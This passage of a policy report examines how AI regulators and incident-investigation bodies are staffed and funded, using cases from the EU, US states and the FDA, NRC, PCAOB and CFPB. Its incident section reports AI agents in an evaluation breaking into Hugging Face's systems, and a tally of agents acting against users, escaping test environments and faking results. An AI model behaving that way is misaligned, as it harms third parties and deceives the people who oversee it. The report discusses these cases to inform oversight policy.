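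The bill authorizes no money for this work. It would charge large developers a fee, but only enough to cover the cost of registering them, which involves collecting their names, addresses, owners and contact details. Registration is probably the cheapest job in the bill. Congress could still appropriate money for the other jobs, but the new regulator would have to compete for it with the rest of the Commerce Department. With 40 staff at a hypothetical $250,000 each, the regulator would need $10 million a year, as much as CAISI's entire appropriation.

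Obernolte's FRONTIER Act would create enforcement powers without funding them. The money authorized by his other AI bill, H.R. 9363, would go to CAISI, which would gain no enforcement powers under that bill. The department could ask CAISI to do the technical work for the under secretary, though the FRONTIER Act doesn't mention CAISI.

Supporters could reply that the government would need only a small staff, because developers would hire and pay private auditors and verifiers. This would move much of the cost off the public budget. But the under secretary would still have to judge whether each verifier's methods were good enough and whether to revoke its licence if a model it had approved turned out to be dangerous.

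The bill could also leave a gap in enforcement. It would bar states from enforcing laws that impose "new substantive obligations" on developers in areas such as risk disclosure, audits and incident reporting. This ban would take effect on enactment, while the main federal duties would begin six months to a year or more later. If courts read "new" to include New York's act, the state's office could lose much of its work before the federal regulator had hired anyone.

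Lau and colleagues report that in November 2026 Lori Trahan, the bill's main Democratic sponsor, was reworking it so that it would override only weaker state laws. Her version would also expand incident reporting and require audits of AI systems that help build new models. The changes would give the regulator still more to do, but Obernolte hadn't agreed to them.

| Regulator | Main duties | Staff | Money |
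|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Office | Investigate, test and fine makers of general-purpose models | 145, of whom 72 work on safety or compliance | €46.5 million at the start; 38 more posts proposed for 2027 |
| National authorities in the EU | Enforce the rules for most other AI systems | No minimum | National budgets, which must be "adequate" |
| New York's RAISE Act office | Write rules and review developers' filings | No published number in Wiley Rein's summary | No published budget in Wiley Rein's summary |
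| Under secretary in the FRONTIER Act (proposed) | Set safety rules, license verifiers and review incidents | No minimum | Fees for registration only; no authorized sum |

### Whether new AI regulators duplicate old ones

A government might avoid much of the expense of enforcing AI laws by using the regulators it already has. A medicines agency knows how to judge the safety of a diagnostic tool, whether or not it contains AI, and a bank supervisor knows how lending decisions go wrong. A new AI regulator would have to learn these subjects from the beginning. Companies might also have to answer the same questions twice, from officials who disagree.

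Existing regulators also have offices, lawyers and legal powers from the first day, and governments tend to keep them. The AI Act allows member states to assign enforcement to existing regulators, and the Netherlands plans to use ten of them. Spain, by contrast, created a dedicated agency in 2023, and Poland's draft law would create a new commission.

Spreading enforcement over existing bodies can make a shortage of experts worse. If each of Ireland's 15 authorities needed two AI specialists, the country would have to find 30. A shared team of ten might serve all 15 authorities better. The central AI office that Ireland has planned to coordinate the authorities could employ such a team.

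Governments may also treat the existence of a regulator as an excuse not to pay for its new duties. Britain decided in 2023 to rely on its existing regulators for AI, and in February 2024 it announced £10 million to improve their skills. Split equally among ten regulators, that would be £1 million each, perhaps enough to employ a few specialists for two years. A House of Commons committee called the sum clearly insufficient.

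The objection is also weaker for general-purpose models. The same model can write legal letters, answer medical questions and attack a computer network, and no existing regulator covers all three. A sensible division would have each industry's regulator oversee the uses of AI in that industry and one specialised team oversee the models. The EU has adopted roughly this design, although its staffing is uneven.

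### Regulators in poorer countries

Most poor countries have no separate AI regulator. Data protection authorities often come closest, because they can restrict how companies collect and use the personal data that AI models are trained on. Several had legal mandates well before they had working offices.

The law that created Brazil's data protection authority was unusually explicit about funding, specifying that the authority would be created "without increase in expenditure". The authority got its first directors in late 2020, more than two years after Brazil adopted its data protection law. A decree that year gave it 36 posts, for a country of more than 200 million people.

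Even so, in July 2024 it ordered Meta to stop using Brazilians' posts to train AI or be fined R$50,000 a day. Meta suspended the practice, and the authority lifted the order about two months later, after the company agreed to inform users better and make it easier to object. A small regulator can therefore affect a very large company if the breach is visible from outside. Anyone could read Meta's privacy policy, but finding out whether a model can help make a weapon requires engineers and computing power.

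In September 2025, the Brazilian government made the authority a full regulatory agency and created 200 specialist posts, just as a new law on protecting children online gave it major new duties. The AI bill that Brazil's Senate passed in December 2024 would also have it coordinate AI regulation.

South Africa's president signed a data protection law in 2013, but the members of its Information Regulator didn't take office until December 2016, and companies didn't have to comply until July 2021. In 2023 the regulator fined the justice department R5 million for ignoring an order about the department's computer security. The regulator receives its budget through that department.

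Kenya passed a data protection law in 2019 but took a year to appoint its first data protection commissioner. India's parliament passed a data protection law in August 2023 with penalties of up to ₹2.5 billion, but the government didn't issue the rules needed to set up the enforcement board until November 2025.

Some of these delays had little to do with poverty. Germany is rich and was also late with its AI authorities. But a German official can get help from the AI Office on anything that concerns the largest models, while a Kenyan official has no such office. Kenya also has much less influence over a foreign developer, which could leave the Kenyan market without losing much revenue.

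### Sharing inspectors across borders

Countries could share inspectors, which would give poorer ones access to staff they couldn't afford to hire alone. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) does this for nuclear material. Its inspectors check that more than 180 countries aren't diverting material from power stations and laboratories to weapons. They count and measure the material, take samples, install cameras and seals, and compare the results with what each government has declared.

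According to its published budgets, the agency spent about €150 million a year from its regular budget on safeguards in the early 2020s, plus some voluntary contributions. That paid for roughly 3,000 field visits a year, at an average of about €50,000 each, including laboratories and analysis. Member states divide the regular budget largely according to their ability to pay. At the UN's minimum rate of 0.001%, a very poor country's share of the €150 million would be €1,500, less than one inspector's monthly pay.

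Shared inspectorates can run short of money too. Member states barely increased the agency's regular budget, after inflation, from the mid-1980s until 2003, although the amount of nuclear material to check kept rising. Voluntary contributions filled part of the gap, but donors can withdraw them or restrict them to their own priorities.

The IAEA also has powers that funding alone can't provide. Nearly all countries have agreed by treaty to admit its inspectors, and its board can report violations to the UN Security Council. These powers don't guarantee access: North Korea expelled the inspectors in 2009. An AI inspectorate would face another problem, because developers can copy a model in minutes, while enriched uranium stays where it is put and emits radiation that inspectors can measure.

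AI has no comparable inspectorate. The closest equivalent is a network of government AI institutes that began work in November 2024 and is now called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. Its members include the EU, the United States, Britain, Japan, South Korea and Kenya. The network develops shared methods for testing models and documenting the results, but no treaty allows it to inspect companies.

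Shared testing can still save a lot of money. If 20 countries each ran the $200,000 test from the earlier example, they would spend $4 million in total. If one institute ran it for all of them, each country would pay $10,000. The network's members have already tested models together in ten languages, including Kiswahili and Telugu. A model's safeguards may work well in English but poorly in another language, and an institute in California or London might not think to check.

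The EU could help in a similar way. Christoph argues that regulators elsewhere can build on its enforcement if it produces information they can use. Confidentiality rules will limit this, because the AI Office can't simply pass a developer's source code or trade secrets to another government. But it could share its testing methods and a summary of the results. A regulator in Nairobi with three staff could then ask a developer whether it had fixed a known flaw, without having to find the flaw first.

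## Who receives and investigates reports of AI incidents

A regulator can ask a developer about a flaw only after someone has found it. Testers find some flaws, but others first appear in an accident or a near miss. A government then has to pay for somebody to receive reports and decide which ones matter, and for somebody to investigate the worst incidents and explain why they happened. Reading reports costs little, but investigating takes specialists, legal powers and months of work, and Congress has not made anyone responsible for investigating AI incidents.

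### From the report to the published finding

A report usually begins inside a company, when someone notices that something has gone wrong. The company checks whether the event meets the legal definition of a reportable incident, and the government may never hear about events that don't. If the government receives a report, an official has to judge how serious the incident is, ask for any missing information and warn other companies that might have the same problem.

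Only a few reports justify an investigation. Investigators have to stop the evidence from disappearing, get access to it, work out the causes and publish them, and then keep asking whether anyone has followed their advice. Each step needs roughly the following:

| Step | Staff | Legal powers |
|---|---|---|
| Receive the report | A clerk and a secure computer system | A duty on companies to report, and protection for trade secrets |
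| Judge how serious it is | One or two engineers | None beyond the right to read the report |
| Ask for more | Engineers and a lawyer | Power to demand documents |
| Preserve the evidence | An investigator on call | Power to order a company to keep its logs and models |
| Find the causes | Engineers, interviewers and computing power | Access to sites, staff, records and models |
| Publish | Writers and lawyers | Freedom to publish without the company's consent |
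| Follow up the advice | A few analysts | Power to require a written answer |

If a government gets 200 reports a year, and an engineer spends two hours on each and another 40 hours on each of the worst 20, the work takes 1,200 hours, less than one full-time job. One investigation by five people working full-time for six months takes about 4,250 hours, more than three times as long as handling all 200 reports.

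Reports are useful only if someone acts on them. NASA runs a confidential reporting system for American aviation, but the responsible agency can still fail to act on a warning. In January 2025 an airliner and an army helicopter collided near Washington, killing 67 people. According to AP's *Investigators say deadly midair collision near DC followed years of ignored warnings* (2026), there had been a very similar near miss in 2013, and the Federal Aviation Administration had refused a regional supervisor's 2023 request to reduce traffic at the airport.

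### What accident boards do that regulators don't

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which looks for the causes of transport accidents, investigated that collision. Congress modeled the Chemical Safety Board on the NTSB. In WTOP's *Trump administration wants to close the watchdog investigating West Virginia’s chemical disasters* (2026), Jordan Barab, a former workplace safety official, says that OSHA and the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) mainly ask whether a company broke a rule. The Chemical Safety Board, he says, can also examine tired workers, postponed repairs or a change of management, even where no rule covers them. After a toxic leak killed a worker at a DuPont plant in West Virginia in 2010, the board blamed deferred maintenance, poor planning and poor communication between operators.

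A board can investigate what went wrong even if no rule was broken, while a regulator that finds no breach may have to close the case. This difference matters for AI because few rules exist yet.

An accident board can also criticise the regulator. After the collision near Washington, the NTSB blamed a helicopter route that crossed the approach to a runway, and addressed more than 30 of its recommendations to the FAA. The FAA could hardly have been as free to investigate its own failure to move the route.

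The NTSB already investigates some automated systems. In March 2026 it held a hearing on two fatal crashes in which Ford cars with hands-free driving technology had hit stationary vehicles. It found that the drivers had relied too much on the automation and that Ford's system for detecting distracted drivers had worked badly. Ford pointed out that the investigation had found no equipment failures. The board also found that no federal rule requires hands-free driving systems to record data during a crash (Skores, 2026, *NTSB says ‘automation overreliance’ contributed to fatal SUV crashes in 2024*). An AI investigator would face the same problem if a developer had kept no logs.

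The usual complaint about accident boards is that others can ignore them. In September 2026 the NTSB rated as unacceptable the FAA's answers to 11 of 33 recommendations from the Washington investigation (Shepardson 2026, *US NTSB says one-third of FAA answers to safety recommendations are ‘unacceptable’*). Since 2008 the NTSB has also recommended equipment that shows pilots where nearby aircraft are. When a House committee's leaders proposed a bill that did not require it outright, the NTSB's chair called the bill "watered-down" (WTOP 2026, *NTSB chair slams House aviation bill as ‘watered-down’*).

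But the board can criticize without anyone's permission, and legislators were still debating its recommendations a year after the crash. The FAA also moved helicopters away from airliners soon after the collision. A board's recommendations probably work best in the months when people are still paying attention, or when they cost little to carry out.

### The Chemical Safety Board's narrow escapes

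The Chemical Safety Board has had a budget of $14.4 million a year since fiscal 2023. It has about 20 investigators, so it spends about $720,000 per investigator, including support staff and other expenses. The board has issued more than 1,000 recommendations, and companies, trade associations and state regulators have adopted many of them.

President Trump has repeatedly proposed closing the board since his first term. The White House argues that the EPA and OSHA already do its work. Both agencies do send people to the same sites, and some of their interviews and samples must duplicate the board's, so the argument has some merit. It is weaker for the board's main work, because neither agency is well placed to report that its own rules allowed an accident. Early in 2026 the board called the administration's plan to relax chemical safety rules "a significant step backwards". The proposals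 to close the board began long before that criticism, though it is unlikely to have improved the administration's view of the board.

On May 26, 2026, a tank at a paper mill in Longview, Washington, imploded and killed 11 people. The U.S. Chemical Safety and Hazard Investigation Board opened an investigation within a day. At the time, House appropriators were about to consider cutting the board's budget by 43%, to $8.2 million, according to Chemical Processing's *Congress Considers Drastic Budget Cuts to Chemical Safety Board*. A House committee instead approved $14 million for fiscal 2027, about the same as in 2026, according to KIRO 7's *Chemical Safety and Hazard Investigation Board at risk of losing funding* (2026).

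The Longview accident probably helped persuade Congress to keep the board. Marie Gluesenkamp Perez, who represents Longview, sits on the appropriations committee and had promised to fight for the board. But Congress had also rejected earlier plans to close the board, so it might have rejected this one even without the accident.

The House committee gave the board no increase, even though 11 people had died and the board had a large new investigation to pay for. If the board's costs rose 3% a year, $14.4 million in 2027 would buy only what $12.8 million bought in 2023. Both chambers and the president still had to approve the committee's figure. This is a single case, but like the brief interest in flood protection after Hurricane Katrina, it suggests that a disaster can protect a budget for a year without leading to sustained increases.

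Gluesenkamp Perez said after the accident that the board also had three vacant seats, as Common Dreams' *‘Profits Over Safety’* reports. The board was still working in late November. Bureaucracy Times' *Chemical Safety Board Renews Warning on Industrial Fire Safeguards* (2026), an article on a small news site, describes a new warning about equipment for shutting off leaks remotely, a safety gap linked to three disasters in 2019. The board's recommendations to the EPA and OSHA on the subject had been open for more than two years.

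### Who reads the AI reports

California's frontier AI law, SB 53, requires developers to report the most serious incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services. According to the California Senate Committee on Budget and Fiscal Review (2026), the governor's budget for 2026-27 gives the office $3 billion and 1,914 posts, but about $2.4 billion of that is for a programme that mainly handles grants and disaster funding. These totals don't show how many people read the AI reports, or whether those people could tell a minor fault from an early sign of something dangerous.

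*Trust but Verify* (2026), by Ziosi and 12 co-authors, led by Scott Singer of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, lists the sorting of incident reports among the design choices California still has to get right. It also calls on the state to ensure that companies report enough information about serious incidents. Encouragingly, one co-author has since joined the Office of Emergency Services. Another has joined Anthropic, and a member of the group's advisory panel has joined OpenAI, so the state is hiring from the same small pool as the companies whose reports it reads.

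In New York, the RAISE Act office will receive incident reports. It will also write rules and read risk summaries, so a serious report could arrive while the staff are busy with that work.

The EU's AI Act requires serious incidents to be reported. Reports about the models behind chatbots go to the AI Office, whose safety team of 38 also has tests and investigations to run. Reports about faulty hiring systems go to national authorities, which many states were late in choosing, so these reports could be much harder to file.

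In November 2026, legislators from both parties in the US House of Representatives started an AI Safety and Innovation Caucus with more than two dozen members. According to Lau and colleagues, when an AI system malfunctions or someone compromises it, the caucus plans to assess the causes and advise Congress, drawing on its members' contacts in industry, government and the intelligence services. This could help Congress react quickly, but a caucus is a voluntary group and can't issue subpoenas. It would learn only what its contacts chose to share, and some of them may work for the company involved.

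A law can also define incidents too narrowly. Pho (2026) reports in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* that, according to California, the attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 did not meet SB 53's reporting threshold. Nobody had to report one of the most serious AI incidents of the year to the Office of Emergency Services, and more staff at the office would not have changed that.

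OpenAI has since asked California to expand the law, according to Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*. The change would require developers to monitor models during training and evaluation for conduct that, like that of OpenAI's own agents, could break through another organisation's security and expose its confidential information.

### Who investigated the attack on Hugging Face

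OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets for other organisations, while OpenAI was evaluating their hacking skills. The attack peaked between July 11 and 13. *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026) reports that OpenAI didn't know about it until a week later. Hugging Face announced the intrusion on July 16. The next day OpenAI contacted the company as a customer to find out whether its own data was safe. OpenAI found evidence on July 20 that its agents were responsible, and said so publicly on July 21.

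A reporting duty on developers would therefore have produced no reports before July 20. An incident body also needs to receive reports from victims, who may notice an incident before the developer does.

Hugging Face published its own account on July 29, and OpenAI published a 37-page report on August 26. The same day, the research organisations METR and Redwood Research released a 91-page analysis that OpenAI had requested. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), is unusually open about the terms of that work.

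Two people from METR and one from Redwood worked at OpenAI's offices for six days in all. The plan was for two days, but OpenAI invited them back twice to examine more data. METR took no payment from OpenAI, so it had to fund its researchers from other sources. OpenAI did let the team use one of its models for free to analyse the evidence, and the team estimates that it used about $400,000 worth. That is more than $22,000 of computing per person per day, and a conventional accident board has no comparable expense.

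The investigators received about 1,300 records of individual agents' actions and reasoning, and talked in some depth to nine OpenAI researchers. They could request more data but could not search OpenAI's systems themselves. They also could not run the main model involved in the attack, which OpenAI said was unavailable to its own researchers too.

OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the report, apart from a general description of the scope and terms. The investigators say they noted every removal that was important to their conclusions. One of these removals concerns how the main model was trained and used, which is important to any question about causes.

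Wijk and colleagues had more material than three people could read, so they relied heavily on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse it. Some of the attacking agents had run on the same model. They did not catch the model lying, but they could not rule out that it had misled them. A public investigator would need a way to analyse such records without depending on a model from the company under investigation.

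The agreed questions mostly concerned the agents' behaviour between July 7 and 13. The investigators did not examine how that behaviour arose in training, whether it was part of a wider pattern, how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked or whether its planned repairs would be effective. Checking OpenAI's own report was also not part of their task, and they didn't see it before publication.

### What the public inquiries could ask

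After the Hugging Face security incident, Senator Josh Hawley sent OpenAI a letter on September 9 asking for documents by October 1 (MeriTalk, *Hawley Opens OpenAI Probe Over Hugging Face Security Incident*). Alabama's attorney general subpoenaed the company to find out whether its safety controls had broken consumer protection law (Kanchwala, *OpenAI Under Investigation Over Hugging Face Hack Tied To Cybersecurity Test*). The EU's AI Office also requested information. The FBI declined to comment on the incident (Combs, 2026, *Did OpenAI underplay or overstate 'unprecedented cyber incident'?*), so outsiders couldn't tell whether it was investigating.

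Hawley accused OpenAI of knowing that its agents were misbehaving and letting the evaluations continue. OpenAI says it didn't know about the break-in at the time, but concedes that some early signals could have led it to respond sooner. Both accounts could be true, since its staff may have seen strange behaviour without realising that the agents were attacking another company. The outside investigators couldn't settle the question because it wasn't part of their assignment.

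When Hawley wrote his letter, no public body had independently established when OpenAI's staff first knew of the misbehaviour, why the model had learned to behave this way or whether it would do so again. Documents might show when staff knew, but answering the other two questions probably requires people who can study the training data and run the model, if the company still has a working copy. A senator's office and a state attorney general don't normally employ such people, and the attorney general was looking for a breach of consumer law rather than a technical cause.

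### Whether AI needs a standing investigation board

The Hugging Face investigation is a good argument for a permanent board because outsiders couldn't answer the most important questions even though OpenAI cooperated. OpenAI selected the investigators, agreed the scope with them and controlled what they could publish. A less willing company could have refused an outside investigation. A public board could choose its own questions and order a company to preserve a model.

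METR has documented 44 incidents in which agents from major developers acted against their users' intentions, escaped from test environments or faked results, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. It wants companies to keep track of such incidents and independent researchers to lead or review investigations of the worst ones, with the ability to run the models and analyse training data. METR has an interest in this proposal because it would be an obvious candidate for the work, but its account of the limits at OpenAI supports the proposal.

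A board should also be separate from the government's testers. If CAISI had examined a model and missed the flaw that later caused an accident, it would have the same difficulty investigating that accident as the FAA would have had investigating the collision near Washington.

Investigating AI incidents would cost a modest amount. Ten specialists at a hypothetical $300,000 each would cost $3 million a year. If a thorough investigation needed $2 million of computing and outside help, five times what METR and Redwood used in six days, four investigations a year would cost $8 million. The $11 million total is less than the Chemical Safety Board's budget.

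A serious objection to an investigation board is that it may be too slow. The NTSB took a year to reach its findings on the collision and about two years to hold its hearing on the Ford crashes, while METR and Redwood published six weeks after the attack. Aircraft and cars stay in use for decades, so a late report can still prevent accidents, but a developer may have replaced an AI model several times by then. A board could release early findings and finish the rest later. Some causes, such as weak monitoring of agents during tests, would outlast any one model, so the later findings could still be useful.

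In September 2026, the three state legislators who wrote the frontier AI laws of California, New York and Illinois asked developers to negotiate their own safety pact, with independent verification, because they worried that AI was likely to advance faster than governments could act (KTVU's *Lawmakers call on AI companies to establish safety pact* (2026)). They didn't see the pact as a replacement for government action.

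A board could also make companies less open. OpenAI's researchers talked to METR voluntarily and at short notice, but they might have brought lawyers to a meeting with government investigators. The usual remedy is to give the board no power to impose fines or assign blame, as Congress did with the Chemical Safety Board. This would help less in a case like Hugging Face, where a company also has to worry about prosecutors and the victim.

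A board may find it harder to recruit ten engineers who can investigate a frontier model than to fund them. Those engineers could also work for CAISI, AISI, the AI Office or a developer, and the board might have little for them to do between major incidents. It could instead keep a smaller permanent staff and bring in outside specialists when needed, provided that it checked them for ties to the company involved. Congress could also put the staff inside the NTSB, which already has investigators and experience with automated driving, though the NTSB would then have to divide its attention between AI incidents and transport accidents.

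A board would also be easy to underfund, because it would have no customers, collect no fines and sometimes embarrass the government that paid for it. If it depended on a yearly appropriation, it would probably be treated much like the Chemical Safety Board, perhaps even in a year with a serious accident.

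## Paying for regulators through levies and fees

An AI investigation board would be harder to underfund if its money didn't depend on a yearly appropriation. Many regulators get most of their money from the companies they oversee, through user fees, levies or both. This costs taxpayers little, which removes one of politicians' main reasons to refuse funding. But somebody still decides how much the regulator may collect and spend, and may not want it to do its job.

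### How an industry shares the bill

A levy usually starts with a total, *T*, that the regulator needs for the year. The law picks a measure of size, such as revenue or number of users, and each company pays

*T* × (the company's size ÷ the combined size of all the companies)

When an industry shrinks, the design of the levy determines whether the remaining companies pay more or the regulator receives less. Suppose a regulator needs $10 million and divides that cost among three companies in proportion to their revenues of $5 billion, $3 billion and $2 billion. They pay $5 million, $3 million and $2 million. If the smallest company closes and the regulator's costs stay the same, the other two have to pay $6.25 million and $3.75 million. If the law instead fixed the rate at 0.1% of revenue, those two would pay the same as before, and the regulator would have only $8 million.

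The four regulators below all send out their own bills, but their legislatures have kept very different amounts of control.

| Regulator | Who sets the total | How companies share it | Can the legislature stop the money? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Food and Drug Administration (US), for drug reviews | Congress, by a formula it renews every five years | By application and by product on sale | Yes, in the yearly appropriation or by letting the fee law lapse |
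| Nuclear Regulatory Commission (US) | Congress, every year | By hours of work and type of licence | Yes, in the yearly appropriation |
| Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (US) | The board, if the Securities and Exchange Commission approves | Mostly by stock market value | Only by changing the law |
| European Commission, for very large online platforms | The Commission, from its estimated costs | By number of users, up to 0.05% of worldwide profit | Only by changing the law |

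### Fees for drug reviews

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has charged drug companies for reviews since 1992. In fiscal 2027 a company pays $4,600,753 for an application that includes clinical data and half that for one that doesn't, according to RAPS's *FDA unveils FY 2027 user fee rates*. The company also pays $416,857 a year for each approved product. Different strengths of a drug count as separate products, up to five per application.

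These fees are slightly lower than in 2026, although the base total rose by almost 6% to $1.515 billion. The agency calculates the total first, then divides it by the number of applications and products it expects to charge for. Lachman Consultants' *PDUFA User Fees Announced for 2027* (2026) explains that the expected number of applications is a ten-year average and suggests a recent recovery in applications may have lowered the fee.

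The fees paid for many more FDA reviewers. In 2002 the General Accounting Office, Congress's auditor, reported that the agency's review staff had grown by about three quarters since the fees began. The median time to approve a standard new drug had fallen from about 27 months in 1993 to about 14 months in 2001. The law tied the money to deadlines, so better management may explain some of the faster approvals, but the agency could hardly have met those deadlines with as few reviewers as it had before.

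Critics say that the fees have made the FDA serve the drug companies. The pressure comes through the renewal of the law rather than through individual decisions, since a company pays the same fee whether the agency approves or rejects its drug. Every five years the agency and the industry negotiate performance goals, most of which concern speed, and Congress then renews the fees on those terms. An agency that had angered the companies would enter the next negotiation with much of its payroll at stake. The current law expires in September 2027, according to the FDA's *Prescription Drug User Fee Amendments*.

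The evidence on whether the FDA's fee system has let dangerous drugs through is mixed. The General Accounting Office found that companies had withdrawn, for safety reasons, 3.1% of the new drugs approved in the years before the fees and 3.5% of those approved in the first eight years after. That is about six drugs compared with nine, so the difference could easily be chance. In 2008 Daniel Carpenter and two colleagues found that drugs approved just before a review deadline were more likely than others to run into safety problems. FDA staff disputed the data, and the researchers corrected some of it but stood by their main result. If they are right, the deadlines did more harm than the fees. A legislature could fund a regulator through fees without giving it similar deadlines.

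Congress also kept control of the fees. The FDA can collect and spend them only as far as the yearly appropriation allows, and only if Congress also gives it a minimum amount of ordinary funding. During a shutdown, it can use fees it has already collected, but it can't accept a new application that requires a fee. The fees also did not protect the agency's staff from the large government job cuts of 2025.

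### Cost recovery from nuclear reactors

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) licenses and inspects American reactors. By law it must recover about 100% of its annual budget, excluding some activities, from the companies it regulates, according to the NRC's *Fee Schedules; Fee Recovery for Fiscal Year 2025* (2025). Its budget for fiscal 2026 is $971.5 million, and in March it proposed to collect $189.4 million in hourly charges for its staff's work and $630.3 million in annual fees, according to the American Nuclear Society's *NRC asks for comments on FY 2026 fees proposal* (2026).

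Operators pay the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) $5.554 million a year for each power reactor, according to PolicyRisk's *Nuclear Regulatory Commission Updates License Fees*. Fees for the country's roughly 95 reactors total about $530 million, nearly two thirds of what the NRC recovers. If ten reactors closed and the agency's costs stayed the same, the fee for each remaining reactor would rise to about $6.2 million. Congress partly anticipated this in a 2019 law that limits how fast the reactor fee can rise.

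Congress still appropriates the NRC's budget every year, but cutting work funded by fees wouldn't reduce the deficit. If Congress removed $10 million of inspections that reactor owners pay for, the fees would also fall by $10 million. In the budget-setter's inequality, the cost *C* is therefore close to zero. Congress also counts these fees against the agency's spending, which it doesn't do with the fines that an enforcement agency hopes to collect. Legislators could still cut the NRC's budget because reactor owners want them to, but they couldn't honestly justify the cut as a saving for taxpayers.

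New companies complained that they couldn't afford to have the Nuclear Regulatory Commission review their reactor designs. Congress responded with a lower hourly rate for developers of advanced reactors, now $154 instead of $337, according to the American Nuclear Society's *NRC news*. At that rate, a 10,000-hour review would cost $1.54 million instead of $3.37 million. The commission leaves the cost of the discount out of other licensees' fees (Nuclear Regulatory Commission, 2026). Taxpayers cover it instead, so established companies don't have to subsidise their future competitors.

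### The fee that pays the audit regulator

After accounting scandals at Enron and WorldCom, Congress created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) in 2002 to inspect the firms that audit listed companies. Most of its money comes from the listed companies, so an audit firm that dislikes an inspection can't threaten to withhold the board's funding. Thousands of companies pay, so the budget doesn't depend much on any one of them.

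The PCAOB doesn't need an appropriation, but its budget must be approved by the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates the stock markets. In January 2026 the SEC approved $362.1 million for the year, 9.4% less than in 2025. Thomson Reuters' *SEC Approves PCAOB's 2026 Budget with Major Cuts to Spending* reports that the fee fell by 18.4% to $306 million. Listed companies pay $280.3 million of this and brokers pay the rest. The board also cut its chair's pay by 52% and expected to shrink from 864 staff to 817 by the end of the year, according to Thomson Reuters' *PCAOB Slashes 2026 Budget, Board Member Salaries in Historic Move*.

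The budget cut saved taxpayers nothing, because they hadn't been funding the PCAOB. The SEC's chair, Paul Atkins, said the board's fee "functions as a tax" on listed companies and called the budget review a crucial check on the board's power, according to King & Spalding's *SEC Approves 2026 PCAOB Budget* (2026). He has a point, since a body that can bill an entire industry needs someone to check whether it is spending too much. The PCAOB's chair had been earning far more than most senior officials, and would still earn about $323,000. But whoever approves the budget can also shrink it, and for the PCAOB that is a few presidential appointees rather than Congress.

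Congress can still abolish a regulator that is funded by levies. In 2025 the House of Representatives passed a bill that would have closed the PCAOB and given its work to the SEC, but the provision failed in the Senate on a procedural ruling.

### The EU's charge on large online platforms

The European Commission charges the largest online platforms and search engines for supervising them under the Digital Services Act. Each company's share depends on its average number of monthly users in the EU. The law caps each company's fee at 0.05% of its worldwide net income in the previous year, though some news reports describe this cap as the rate.

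Because the limit depends on profit, a popular platform that loses money pays nothing. Suppose supervision costs €30 million and three platforms have the same number of users, so each owes €10 million. If one made a loss, its limit is zero and the other two have to pay €15 million each, provided their own limits allow it. Meta and TikTok objected to this when they challenged their fees, according to Catenaa's *Meta, TikTok win EU court fight over tech fees* (2025). The objection is fair, because a platform's losses don't make it any easier to supervise.

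In September 2025 the EU's General Court annulled the decisions that had set the two companies' fees for 2023, on much narrower grounds. It ruled that the Commission should have set out its method for counting users in a delegated act, a kind of secondary law that the European Parliament and national governments can block, rather than in the decisions themselves. The European Audiovisual Observatory notes that the court still upheld the Commission's right to apply one common method to all platforms.

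The companies got no refund. Brussels Signal's *Meta and TikTok defeat European Commission in court on DSA fees* (2025) reports that the court found nothing wrong with the duty to pay and kept the annulled decisions in force for up to 12 months after the judgments became final, so that the Commission could correct the procedure and issue new decisions. Meta could easily afford the €11 million fee it expected for 2024, since it had made a profit of about $39 billion the year before. Large companies will challenge even a trivial charge if the formula looks legally weak, and a legislature can reduce that risk by writing the formula into the law.

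The EU's limit would work badly for AI, because a developer with $50 billion in revenue could spend all of it on computing power and owe nothing.

### The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau

Supporters of independent funding often say that it keeps a regulator safe from politics. The US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) has been the most severe test of that claim. Congress created the bureau in 2010 to protect people from unfair loans and other financial products. Lawmakers kept it out of the yearly appropriations because they expected banks to lobby against its budget.

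The CFPB gets its money from the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, which earns income from the bonds it owns. Every quarter the Federal Reserve must transfer the amount that the CFPB's director considers "reasonably necessary", up to a yearly limit. Lenders argued that this was unconstitutional because only Congress may appropriate money. In May 2024 the Supreme Court rejected their argument by seven votes to two. Justice Clarence Thomas wrote that an appropriation need only be a law that identifies a source of public money and what the government may spend it on, and the 2010 law did both.

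In 2025 Congress lowered the limit on the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's funding to $445 million, 43% below the 2024 limit of $785.4 million reported in American Banker's *Vought capitulates to court order, asks for CFPB funding* (2026). It did this through a budget law, which needs only a simple majority in the Senate. The bureau's independent funding didn't depend on a yearly vote, but Congress could still reduce it by passing a new law.

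The greater danger to the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) came from its own director. In February 2025 President Trump put Russell Vought, the White House budget director, in charge of the bureau. Vought told the Federal Reserve that the bureau needed no money for the next quarter, and the bureau stopped examining financial companies. In November the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel gave him a legal argument for requesting no money. The 2010 law funds the bureau from the Federal Reserve's "combined earnings". The office reasoned that if "earnings" means profits, a central bank that is losing money has nothing to transfer.

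The argument depends on whether "earnings" means revenue or profit. A shop that sells $10 million of goods and spends $11 million has earned $10 million in the first sense and lost $1 million in the second. In December 2025 Amy Berman Jackson, a federal judge in Washington, ruled that the law means everything the Federal Reserve takes in. She called the new reading an "unsupported and transparent attempt to starve" the bureau, Fortune (2025) reports. Consumer Finance Monitor's *Why Judge Jackson is wrong* (2026) argues that her reading creates a serious constitutional problem of its own.

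In January 2026 Vought requested and received $145 million for the first three months of the year, while repeating that he disagreed with the judge. In March a second judge, in California, ruled in a case brought by three community groups that Vought's earlier refusal to request money had been unlawful. The judge ordered the bureau to keep requesting it, according to Banking Dive. By then the full federal appeals court in Washington had agreed to rehear a related case about whether the administration could dismiss more than 1,400 of the bureau's employees.

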